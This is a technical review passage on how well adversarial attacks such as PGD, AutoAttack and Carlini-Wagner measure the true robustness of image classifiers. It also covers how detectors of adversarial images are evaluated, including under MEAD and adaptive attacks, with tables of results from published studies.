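Gradient masking doesn't always bias CLEVER and an attack in the same direction. On a staircase function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, both would make the network look robust. But in Gomes's results, the gradient of the error on the network trained with FGSM at 16/255 is about 36 times as large as on a network trained with PGD at 8/255. The error rises sharply close to the image and then falls again, which misleads a single-step attack. Gomes did not compute CLEVER, which uses a different gradient, but gradients this steep would tend to lower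 its score. CLEVER might therefore make this network look fragile while FGSM made it look robust, and a validation against FGSM would count CLEVER's correct result as an error.

Gomes validated the five measures by correlating them with two gaps in accuracy, one between FGSM and PGD and the other between FGSM and AutoAttack. The best measure also compares FGSM with PGD, so it agrees with the first gap partly by construction. The second gap is a fairer test, but it reveals gradient masking only where AutoAttack overcomes it. A network that masked its gradients well enough to defeat AutoAttack too would show no gap, and correctly flagging that network would lower a measure's correlation with the gap.

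## How far attack results lie from true robustness

Researchers can directly measure a reference attack's error only when a verifier can compute the true robustness, which in practice means on small networks. On larger networks they can compare attacks with each other, which shows when one attack is worse than another but not how far the better one's result is from the true robustness.

### Provably smallest perturbations

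Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested the Carlini-Wagner attack on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. They took ten images and tried to turn each into each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 cases. For every case they started from the attack's example and used the verifier Reluplex to check whether a closer one existed. By repeatedly halving the range in which the smallest perturbation could lie, they found its size to within 0.001, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. These are the L∞ results for the cases that the verifier solved in time:

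| Network | Cases solved | Attack's average distance | True average minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

In many cases the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% below the distance the attack found, a much larger gap than the average. When the attack did badly for one target digit, it often did badly for other targets on the same image, so taking the smallest of the nine distances may not remove the error. In the worst cases, the gradient first led away from the closest adversarial example, and the attack found a more distant one instead. A small first step in the right direction fixed this, but random first steps did not help much.

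These errors matter more for ranking images than for comparing the two networks. On the 35 cases solved for both networks, adversarial training raised the average true minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The average distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, so the attack alone would have given nearly the right comparison.

The gap is unknown for the harder cases, which the verifier ran out of time to solve. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the solved cases but 0.063 for all 90, so the unsolved cases were mostly images further from the boundary.

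### Exact robust accuracy

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed exact robust accuracy for somewhat larger networks. They rewrote each network as a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. If the allowed perturbations can move a ReLU unit's input x anywhere between a negative value l and a positive value u, the constraints on its output y = max(x, 0) are

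$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. A unit whose input can't change sign needs no such variable, which avoids most of the computation. One of the tested networks has 4,804 units, but for perturbations of up to 0.1, an average of only about 121 units per image have inputs that could change sign. The solver took 3.5 seconds per image.

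Tjeng and colleagues tested four versions of this network, each trained on handwritten digits to resist a different perturbation size. Their solver determined whether an adversarial example existed for every test image. The last column below is the share of correctly classified but vulnerable images for which PGD found no adversarial example.

| ε (L∞) | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Missed by PGD |
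|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 95.8% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 88.6% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 73.9% | 60.8% | 51.0% | 43% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD overstates robust accuracy by almost ten points, and about one in six of the images that survive it are actually vulnerable. At ε = 0.1, it overstates robust accuracy by only 0.3 points but misses one in nine vulnerable images. An attack used as the reference can therefore be accurate enough for scoring a model and still mislabel many of the vulnerable images that a predictor is meant to identify.

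Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD with a single random start nearly always succeeded on images with small margins, and that its success rate fell sharply as the true margin approached ε. These misses do limited harm to the AUROC of a good predictor, because the mislabelled images rank next to the truly robust ones when images are ordered by true margin. But at the same true margin, PGD did worse on networks trained for larger perturbations, so its errors won't cancel out when researchers compare differently trained models.

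The solver succeeded on these networks partly because their training made them easy to verify. An adversarially trained network of the same design had about 546 uncertain units per image and took 39 times as long to verify, and the solver could not settle some images. On CIFAR-10, the solver came close to an exact result for a network with 107,496 units, placing its robust accuracy between 22.4% and 22.7%, compared with 23.5% under PGD. But that network classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly. These studies show that a standard attack can badly overestimate robustness, but not how large its error is on a classifier accurate enough to be useful.

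### Comparing one attack with the best of several

When a verifier can't handle a network, researchers can run several attacks and compare each one's result with the lowest robust accuracy that any of them finds. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) did this for L2 perturbations on nine networks. For each of three image datasets, it tested one network with ordinary training, one with adversarial training under L2, and one with adversarial training under L∞.

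They added an attack of their own that finds the closest adversarial example in one region at a time, rather than following the gradient of the model's error. Within each region, no ReLU unit switches on or off, so the network is linear. The attack tries up to 500 regions from each starting point, choosing each new one near the best example so far. The table gives the average gap in percentage points to the lowest accuracy found, with the largest gap in brackets.

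| Attack | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 23.7 (78.0) | 3.6 (16.0) | 6.9 (22.8) |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 10.1 (50.4) | 2.4 (12.6) | 5.2 (20.4) |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 16.8 (61.2) | 1.7 (4.2) | 0.4 (1.8) |
| DeepFool | 31.4 (90.0) | 6.4 (11.4) | 8.1 (12.2) |
| Linear regions (the new attack) | 0.5 (5.0) | 0 (0) | 0.6 (1.4) |

Since the lowest accuracy found is itself only an upper bound, all of these gaps may be too small.

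The average for PGD with 10,000 starts on MNIST is misleading because 95% of it comes from one network, the one trained under L∞. On the other two, PGD was never more than 2.8 points above the best result. At ε = 2, the L∞-trained network kept 81.2% accuracy against PGD with one start, 53.6% against PGD with 10,000 starts and 64.4% against Carlini-Wagner. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 3.2%, barely more than the undefended network's 0.2%. Based on PGD with one start alone, it would have ranked as the most robust of the three.

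Combining attacks helps because an attack that works well on two networks may fail completely on a third, even with thousands of restarts, and the new attack isn't always the strongest. On the L2-trained digit network at ε = 2.5, accuracy was 41.6% under the new attack and 36.6% under PGD with 10,000 starts.

### What AutoAttack combines, and why

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to prevent what they considered the two most common failures of PGD. The first is a badly chosen step size. Their version, APGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the model's error, or if the best result has stopped improving. The user chooses only the number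 of steps.

The second failure comes from the measure of error that PGD usually tries to increase, the cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A network can reach that state by multiplying all its logits by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein therefore add a loss that such scaling can't affect. If z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits, this difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

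$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The DLR loss is a ratio of differences between logits, so multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change it. On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD left 79.7% accuracy with cross-entropy and 41.2% with the DLR loss.

AutoAttack runs APGD once with each loss. The DLR version targets nine wrong classes in turn, as does FAB, the third attack. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries per image. The following table gives each attack's largest shortfall against the best of the four, over 49 models:

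| Attack used alone | Largest shortfall (points) |
|---|---|
| APGD, DLR loss | under 12 |
| FAB | 59 |
| Square Attack | 70 |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 89 |

Each attack failed badly on at least one defence, but another attack always did much better there. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB caused no misclassifications and APGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 32.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%.

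### Published robustness against AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recently published defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The exception was a model whose designers had run PGD with 180 restarts, where AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. AutoAttack also gave lower figures in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven.

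The individual results allow a calculation of how much the choice of reference would matter to a predictor. For the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, the median reduction is 4.0 points and the mean is 11.5, because most published figures were slightly too high and nine were far too high. Spearman's ρ between the published order and AutoAttack's order is only 0.38. The two models with the highest published figures, 68.7% and 66.9%, come 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack. A predictor that matched AutoAttack's order exactly would have looked poor against the published results. (Some of those results used only part of the test set, which adds some noise.)

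One digit classifier in the study had a robust accuracy that its designers had proved was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack estimated it at 93.96%, which was at most 0.64 points too high. The designers' own attack had given 96.38%, which was at least 2.4 points too high. On their own, three of AutoAttack's four components would also have overstated robustness by at least 0.9 points, and nearly all of the improvement came from the fourth, Square Attack.

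Standard PGD still overestimates robustness in newer work. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a 2025 paper on fast adversarial training, reports 51.3% accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

### Checking that an attack has worked

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for signs of trouble in the attack's run instead of judging only its result. They define six indicators:

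- The gradients are zero or unusable.
- The model's predictions change from one run to the next on the same input.
- The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that isn't one.
- The search is still improving when its steps run out.
- Examples made on a substitute network fool only the substitute.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

Each failed check points to a remedy, such as more steps or a different loss. But an attack can pass all six checks and still be far from the best result. When the Carlini-Wagner attack settled on a distant adversarial example, it had succeeded and may have shown no sign of a problem.

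In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test whether an attack can find an adversarial example known to exist. For a given image, they sample points close to it and points at the edge of the ε-ball. They keep the defended network's internal layers but replace its last layer with a small classifier trained to separate the near points from the edge points. The edge points are then adversarial examples by construction, so an attack that finds none is too weak. They make these examples rare enough that random guessing seldom finds one.

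The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed it. Failing is strong evidence that an attack is too weak to serve as a reference, but passing is weaker evidence that it is strong enough, because the test alters the network and the adversarial examples it plants may be easier to find than natural ones.

### AttackBench and local optimality

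In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared attacks over the whole range of perturbation sizes. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks against nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, allowing each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image. For each image they kept the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. These perturbations give the lowest known robust accuracy at every ε, called the lower envelope.

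Let ρ be the model's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ the point where the envelope reaches zero. A is the area under one attack's robust accuracy curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the envelope. The attack's local optimality is

$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

An attack that always matches the best known result scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. An attack's global optimality is its average score over models.

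An attack can have a high local optimality even when it substantially overestimates the average distance. The area under the curve is the average distance at which the attack succeeds, with misclassified images counted as zero and failures as ε₀. Suppose ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 1, A = 0.36 and A* = 0.30. The local optimality is then 0.54/0.60 = 0.90, although the attack's average distance is 20% too large. The score also depends on the most robust image in the test, which sets ε₀. If one unusual image raised ε₀ to 2 and barely changed the two areas, the score would rise to 0.96.

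| CIFAR-10 attack | Norm | Global optimality |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, several target classes | L∞ | 97.6% |
| FGSM, with a search for the smallest ε that works | L∞ | 62.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | 62.5% |
| DeepFool (Foolbox version) | L∞ | 46.8% |
| DDN | L2 | 92.9% |
| DeepFool (Foolbox version) | L2 | 40.6% |

DDN searches for the smallest perturbation by adjusting its direction and length separately. No attack scored 100%, which is another reason to combine attacks. DeepFool's low scores also cast doubt on studies that use it as a reference attack, as Ho and colleagues did for their clustering score.

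The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of attack. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but the version in the ART library scored about 26%. The ART version makes five random starts by default instead of one, and it used up its passes before trying small perturbations. With no limit on computation, the difference might be much smaller. On ImageNet under L∞, APGD scored 39.1% in its original version and 97% in another library that uses the DLR loss by default. Naming APGD alone therefore doesn't fully describe a reference attack.

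*Evaluating the Evaluators*, the 2025 follow-up, uses the same 102 implementations and nine models. It identifies APGD, DDN and two other attacks as consistently strong and warns against using library versions without checking them.

Local optimality measures an attack's distance from the best attack tested, not from the model's true robustness. If all 102 implementations missed the same adversarial examples, the best of them would still score close to 100%.

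### The case for a shared set of attacks

Despite these problems, a strong fixed set of attacks has advantages as a reference. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so researchers can't weaken it by choosing a poor step size, and results from different papers are comparable. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to these fixed settings, its automatic convergence checks and the variety of its attacks. It is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). For large image classifiers, there is usually no exact method to use instead.

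Some evidence also suggests that AutoAttack comes close to the limit of current attacks on adversarially trained models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, a differently designed attack, gives the same robustness estimates as AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without multiple restarts. In Croce and Hein's table, for the 15 most robust of the 25 CIFAR-10 models, combining all four attacks lowers accuracy by at most 0.3 points below the best single attack. If each attack were missing many vulnerable images, the four would probably miss different ones, and combining them would lower accuracy more.

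For five models whose published figures were 23 to 40 points too high, combining the attacks lowers accuracy by a further 0.7 to 2.2 points. The attacks miss different images on those models, so a fifth attack would probably succeed on some images that the other four miss. Anyone using AutoAttack as a reference could report this further drop without extra work, as a warning that a model's figure may still be too high.

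Comparability depends on everyone running the same attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and reduces the steps from 100 to 40, which raises its figures about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. The paper argues that its comparisons are unaffected because every model is evaluated the same way. That holds only if the increase is nearly equal for all models. The top two CIFAR-10 models on the early RobustBench list differ by 0.7 points, so a small difference in the increase could reverse their order.

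A strong reference attack can also leave the models of interest with accuracies too similar to rank. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of many properties of image classifiers, uses a weaker attack because AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. The weaker attack separates the models, but their ranking partly reflects how hard each one is for that particular attack to fool. A smaller ε could separate them without weakening the search for adversarial examples. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at four values of ε from 1/255 to 8/255, so readers can compare its models at a smaller ε.

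### Where AutoAttack still overstates robustness

The same paper argues that gradient masking is unlikely to have inflated its results, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. This is too optimistic as a general rule, because Square Attack can be much weaker than the other attacks. On one of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 models, Square Attack left 35.8% accuracy where APGD with the DLR loss left none. On another, it left 66.8% where AutoAttack as a whole left 26.9%. If the other three attacks had failed on these models, AutoAttack would have greatly overstated their robustness.

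*Auto-ART* recounts several cases in which later work found lower robustness. One concerns "imbalanced gradients". An attack usually tries to raise a wrong class's logit and lower the correct one's at the same time by following the sum of the two gradients. If one gradient is much larger, the sum points almost entirely in that gradient's direction, and the search may miss an adversarial example that the smaller one would have led to. This differs from ordinary gradient masking because neither gradient has to vanish. The Margin Decomposition attack, which handles the two parts separately, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. That count doesn't show how large the overstatements were, or whether they would change a ranking.

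The second case is diffusion-based purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attack too. Attacking the whole system requires computing gradients through many denoising steps and accounting for the random noise. *Auto-ART* cites work from 2025 that found errors in how earlier evaluations computed those gradients. Those evaluations also purified each image only once, although a different draw of noise might have let the attack through. When both problems were corrected, the defence's apparent robustness collapsed. An automatic set of attacks doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, because its gradient-based attacks can only use the gradients they are given.

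These accounts are second-hand, and *Auto-ART* is not always exact. It says that AutoAttack's original re-evaluation found overstatements of more than 10 points "in most cases", but the AutoAttack paper reports them for 13 of 49 deterministic models. Still, the accounts fit Croce and Hein's description of AutoAttack as a minimal test for a new defence, not the ultimate attack. AutoAttack is probably a good reference for comparing ordinary adversarially trained models. A validation also needs an adaptive attack if the defence changes the input, behaves randomly or has an unusual loss.

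### Reporting an interval instead of a single error

A more cautious approach is to stop treating the attack's result as the truth and report what the bounds allow. Suppose certification proves that a model's robust accuracy is at least 35%, and the best attack shows that it is at most 50%. If a predictor gives 48%, its absolute error is between 0 and 13 points. Its signed error is between −2 and +13, so it could be far too high but only slightly too low. For a prediction ŷ and bounds L and U,

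$$\max(0,\;L-\hat y,\;\hat y-U)\;\le\;|\hat y-y|\;\le\;\max(\hat y-L,\;U-\hat y)$$

Averaging each side over the models gives an interval for the MAE. A prediction outside the bounds must be wrong. In this example, a prediction of 55% would be at least 5 points too high, however weak the attack.

When two predictions both fall inside the bounds, the bounds often don't determine which predictor is better. Suppose the true value lies between 35% and 50%, and one predictor gives 48% while a second gives 40%. The second predictor's error is between 0 and 10 points, and the first is closer only if the true value is above 44%. Reporting the midpoint, 42.5%, guarantees an error of at most 7.5 points, a better guarantee than either predictor offers.

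Ranking needs narrow intervals, because two models have a certain order only if one's lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues' five digit classifiers at ε = 0.1 meet this condition for nine of ten pairs:

| Network | ReLU units | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for certification | 48,064 | 97.26% to 97.27% |
| Small convolutional, trained for certification | 4,804 | 95.62% |
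| Small convolutional, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 92.79% to 95.79% |
| Two hidden layers, adversarially trained | 400 | 90.26% |
| One hidden layer, trained for a different certificate | 500 | 69.19% to 85.64% |

On harder images, the intervals are much wider. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Chiu and colleagues verified had a gap of 14.5 points between its bounds. If each of Croce and Hein's 25 CIFAR-10 models had an interval of that width below its AutoAttack figure, the bounds would determine the order of only 131 of the 300 pairs. They would not rank the models near the top of a leaderboard, where neighbours are often less than a point apart. Real intervals would likely be even wider, because certification methods usually prove very little about large networks that weren't trained for them.

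The width of an interval also depends on how easy the network is to verify, which is different from how robust it is. The 500-unit network in the table has the widest interval, while a network with almost a hundred times as many units has one of the narrowest. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights in the 500-unit network to zero, and rescaled the rest. Its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.04 points, but the interval shrank from 16.5 points to 3.2, with bounds of 81.7% and 85.0%. Most of the original interval therefore came from the solver running out of time. If a predictor were tested on both versions, its error would appear much more uncertain on the original.

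The lower bound can also be wrong in practice. *Auto-ART* notes that the SoundnessBench benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers. A bug that makes a verifier certify a vulnerable image would raise the lower bound too far and make the interval too narrow. Running a strong attack on the certified images is a useful check, because a single success would prove that the certificate or the software is wrong.

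## Whether a detector's results on known attacks hold for new ones

A detector with a high AUROC on known attacks may still perform poorly on adversarial images made in another way.

One response is to agree on a fixed collection of published attacks and test every detector on all of them. As with AutoAttack, this makes results from different papers comparable and stops designers from leaving out the attacks their detector misses. The collection also covers the attacks available in downloadable software, which may be most of those an operator meets. But an attacker whose images keep being detected will change the attack until they aren't. Tests on old attacks don't measure how well the detector catches the changed one, so they are better at showing that a detector fails than that it works.

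### How much depends on the choice of attacks

Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, ran 12 attacks in many configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 images and recorded which altered images two detectors flagged. MagNet redraws each image with a network trained on ordinary images and flags it if the redrawn version differs too much. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for example by reducing its colours, and flags it if the classifier's output changes too much. Both detectors had a false positive rate of about 2%. These are the detection rates for eight of the attacks:

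| Attack | MagNet | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| BIM | 63% | 65% |
| HopSkipJump (sees only the classifier's decisions) | 23% | 12% |
| JSMA | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| FGSM | 5.7% | 4% |
| ZOO (estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs) | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| DeepFool | 3.1% | 3.8% |

A paper that tested MagNet on the first three attacks would report an average detection rate of 78%, and one that used the last three would report 5%. Part of this difference comes from perturbation size. Puccetti and colleagues list settings up to ε = 10 for PGD but only up to 0.01 for FGSM, so many of the PGD images were probably altered much more heavily.

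Puccetti and colleagues tested whether a few attacks could represent the rest. They described each altered image by 12 measures of how it differed from the original, then checked whether attacks with similar measurements also had similar success rates and chances of detection. Only HopSkipJump and the Boundary attack, which both see only the classifier's decisions, grouped together clearly on both classifiers they used. A model trained on the detector's responses to PGD alone or ZOO alone could not predict its responses to the other attacks. They conclude that removing almost any attack from a test could make it less complete. The study is small, but a table with detection rates from 3% to 100% supports their conclusion.

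### MEAD: one missed attack counts as a failure

Averaging a detector's results over many attacks doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker needs only one that works. Granese and colleagues designed MEAD to measure the worst case. They attack each test image in several ways, discard the attempts that don't fool the classifier, and count the image as a false negative unless the detector flags every remaining attempt. They score unaltered images as usual.

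They group the attacks by norm and perturbation size. For PGD, FGSM and BIM, they also vary the objective, which is the quantity the attack tries to increase:

- **Cross-entropy** is the loss that PGD usually tries to increase.
- **Kullback-Leibler divergence** measures how far the classifier's output probabilities have moved from those for the original image.
- **Fisher-Rao distance** measures the same movement with a different geometry.
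- **Gini impurity** is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes, so increasing it leads towards the decision boundary.

One L∞ group can contain 12 attacks, from three algorithms each run with four objectives. Some groups also include Square Attack or Carlini-Wagner. A separate group contains only an attack that shifts and rotates the image.

A detector can be less accurate on attacks that use a different objective from the one it was trained on. Granese and colleagues showed this on an invented two-class problem. A simple detector trained on points attacked with the cross-entropy objective was 71% accurate on attacks of that kind and 62% accurate on Gini attacks. A detector trained on Gini attacks was 87% accurate on those and 63% accurate on cross-entropy attacks.

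They then tested five published detectors. NSS uses statistics that photographs of natural scenes tend to share. LID measures the local dimensionality of the network's features. KD-BU combines the density of the features with an estimate of the network's uncertainty. Those three need manipulated images for training, and Granese and colleagues gave them only PGD images with L∞ perturbations of 0.03125, or about 8/255. The other two, MagNet and feature squeezing, learn from ordinary images alone. These are the AUROCs under MEAD, averaged over the norms:

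| Detector | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.718 | 0.907 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| MagNet | 0.646 | 0.934 |
| LID | 0.640 | 0.854 |
| KD-BU | 0.530 | 0.515 |

On CIFAR-10, even the best detector flags 66% of ordinary images when it catches 95% of manipulated ones. MagNet does very well on the handwritten digits in MNIST but badly on small photographs, so testing it on MNIST alone would have been misleading.

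The three trained detectors also did much worse on single attacks than in the papers that introduced them. Granese and colleagues explain that they trained each detector once and tested it on every attack, instead of training a new one for each. An operator has to do the same, since nobody can train a detector on an attack that hasn't happened yet.

### Reading a worst-case AUROC

The combined result for a group can differ a lot from the results for the attacks in it. For L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average AUROCs of three detectors were:

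| Detector | Cross-entropy | Kullback-Leibler | Fisher-Rao | Gini | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 0.674 | 0.671 | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.629 |
| KD-BU | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.509 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.735 | 0.754 |

Feature squeezing is excellent at detecting the other attacks but weak on Gini attacks. LID does better on Gini attacks, with an AUROC of 0.889 compared with about 0.69 on the rest. So neither detector's result on the usual cross-entropy objective reliably predicts its results on other objectives.

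Feature squeezing scores higher on all four attacks combined than on Gini attacks alone because MEAD discards failed attacks. Suppose the cross-entropy attack fools the classifier on all of 100 images and the Gini attack fools it on 70. Suppose also that a detector catches every cross-entropy attack but only half of the Gini attacks. On Gini attacks alone, it catches 35 of 70, or 50%. In the combined test, it catches the same 35 plus the 30 images on which the Gini attack failed, or 65 of 100. The Gini attack did fail more often in the real test. At the largest L1 perturbation, it fooled the classifier on 70% of images, compared with 95% for the cross-entropy attack.

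Adding an attack can lower the detection rate on images already in the test, but it can't raise it. If a detector had a 95% chance of catching each attack, independently of the others, it would catch all four attacks on an image 81% of the time and all 12 only 54% of the time. Real attacks on the same image resemble each other, so the drop is usually smaller, but L∞ results from groups of 12 or 13 attacks still aren't comparable with L1 results from groups of four. A new attack can raise the combined score only by adding images on which every earlier attack had failed and whose attacked versions are easy to detect.

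Worst-case counting also changes what a useless detector would score. If a detector gives every input an independent random number, and an image has k successful attacks, the lowest of the k numbers beats the number for an ordinary image with probability

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A random score would get a combined AUROC of 0.5 with one attack, 0.2 with four and 0.08 with 12. Granese and colleagues describe KD-BU as worse than a random detector in most settings, which is true only if 0.5 is the standard. For example, KD-BU has a combined AUROC of 0.369 at an L1 perturbation of 10. An average of 2.24 attacks succeeded per image in that setting, and a random score would get about 0.33 with two attacks and 0.25 with three.

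The ranking of the detectors depends on how the attack groups are weighted. The CIFAR-10 averages give equal weight to L1, L2, L∞ and the shift-and-rotate attack, so the shift-and-rotate attack alone counts for a quarter of the result. NSS has an AUROC of 0.885 on that attack, while feature squeezing has 0.627. Without it, feature squeezing would rank above NSS, with an average of about 0.676 compared with 0.663.

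The formula that Granese and colleagues print for a true positive seems to require that every attack be detected and fool the classifier, which is stricter than the rule they describe in words. Their explanation of why a single attack can score below the combined test fits only the rule in words, but one of their results doesn't fit that rule. At an L∞ perturbation of 0.125, NSS has an AUROC of at least 0.993 on each of 12 attacks and 0.094 on the thirteenth, Square Attack. Its combined AUROC is also 0.094. But their success counts imply that Square Attack fooled the classifier on only about a third of images. On the rest, the rule in words required NSS to detect only the other attacks, which it does almost perfectly. The combined AUROC should therefore have been above 0.6, so they may have counted more strictly for this group of attacks.

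NSS usually rates images manipulated by Square Attack as more natural than real photographs. Its 13 AUROCs average 0.93, so the average alone would not have revealed this serious weakness.

### Combining detectors

If different detectors miss different attacks, a combination might miss fewer. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, trained four small networks, each on PGD images made with one of the four objectives. Each network looks at the classifier's logits and gives a probability that the image is manipulated. For every image, the method then picks the combined probability q that keeps the worst disagreement with any of the four as small as possible:

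$$\min_q\ \max_k\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_k\,\|\,q\right)$$

Here q_k is the k-th network's probability, and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With only two answers, manipulated or not, the result depends only on the highest and lowest of the four probabilities. If one network gives 90% and the other three give 10%, q is 50%, whereas the ordinary average is 30%. One high probability can therefore trigger detection even if the other three are low, which is useful when each network has learned to detect a different attack.

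The combination did better than NSS in most of the MEAD groups. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over the four kinds of attack as before, was 0.810, compared with 0.718 for NSS. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, NSS scored below 0.5 on all but one of the L1 and L2 groups, while the combination ranged from 0.542 to 0.960. The largest improvement on CIFAR-10, from 0.094 to 0.889, was in the group with the doubtful Square Attack figure, although the combination also did far better on Square Attack by itself (0.912).

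The method can only use what its member detectors have learned. Its AUROC was 0.534 against one L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Adding NSS as a fifth detector barely changed this, but adding feature squeezing instead raised it to 0.864.

Granese and colleagues also tested the combination on a version of AutoAttack adapted to MEAD. At an L∞ perturbation of 0.25, its AUROC was 0.768, compared with 0.959 on the original 12 attacks. AutoAttack's attacks don't use any information about the detector, so switching to a different fixed set of attacks was enough to lower the result from very good to mediocre.

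### Attackers who know about the detector

All the MEAD attacks try only to fool the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) consider an attacker who does only this the weakest kind, which any detector should easily catch. They also consider an attacker who knows the detector completely and one who knows the method but has to train a copy of the detector on other data.

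They applied these standards to ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than believed, even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. When the attack targeted the detector as well as the classifier, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image collections. The attacks also worked when the attacker had to train copies of the classifier and detector.

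Two of the ten detectors were networks trained to recognise adversarial images. On MNIST, they caught at least 98% of the Carlini-Wagner images made without taking the detectors into account, but an attack designed to evade them succeeded every time. The only protection they gave was to raise the average L2 perturbation the attack needed, from 2.05 for the unprotected classifier to 2.26 with one detector and 2.31 with the other. A true positive rate is of little use here, since the attack keeps searching until it finds an image that gets through. The remaining measure is how much more the attacker has to change the image.

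Later tests had similar results. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, reports that Sharma and Chen broke feature squeezing with a stronger attack in 2018. Carlini and Wagner reported that MagNet is not robust either.

The minimax combination's designers tested it against attackers who know all four of its networks. These attacks have the added aim of fooling those networks, and the evaluator chooses how much weight that aim gets. The table gives the AUROCs on CIFAR-10, where an image again counts as detected only if the combination catches every attack.

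| Perturbation limit | Attack ignores the detector | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, ε = 40 | 0.921 | 0.491 | 0.568 | 0.686 | 0.725 |
| L2, ε = 1 | 0.914 | 0.472 | 0.578 | 0.699 | 0.731 |
| L∞, ε = 0.25 | 0.959 | 0.365 | 0.474 | 0.625 | 0.654 |

An evaluator who tried only a weight of 10 would have reported 0.654 in the last row, although an attacker with the same knowledge of the detector could have lowered it to 0.365. The smallest weight did the most damage, so a weight between 0 and 0.1 might do even more. Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious way of targeting a detector often makes it look much stronger than it is. An adaptive attack can be badly designed like any other, so its results also give only an upper bound on how well the detector works.

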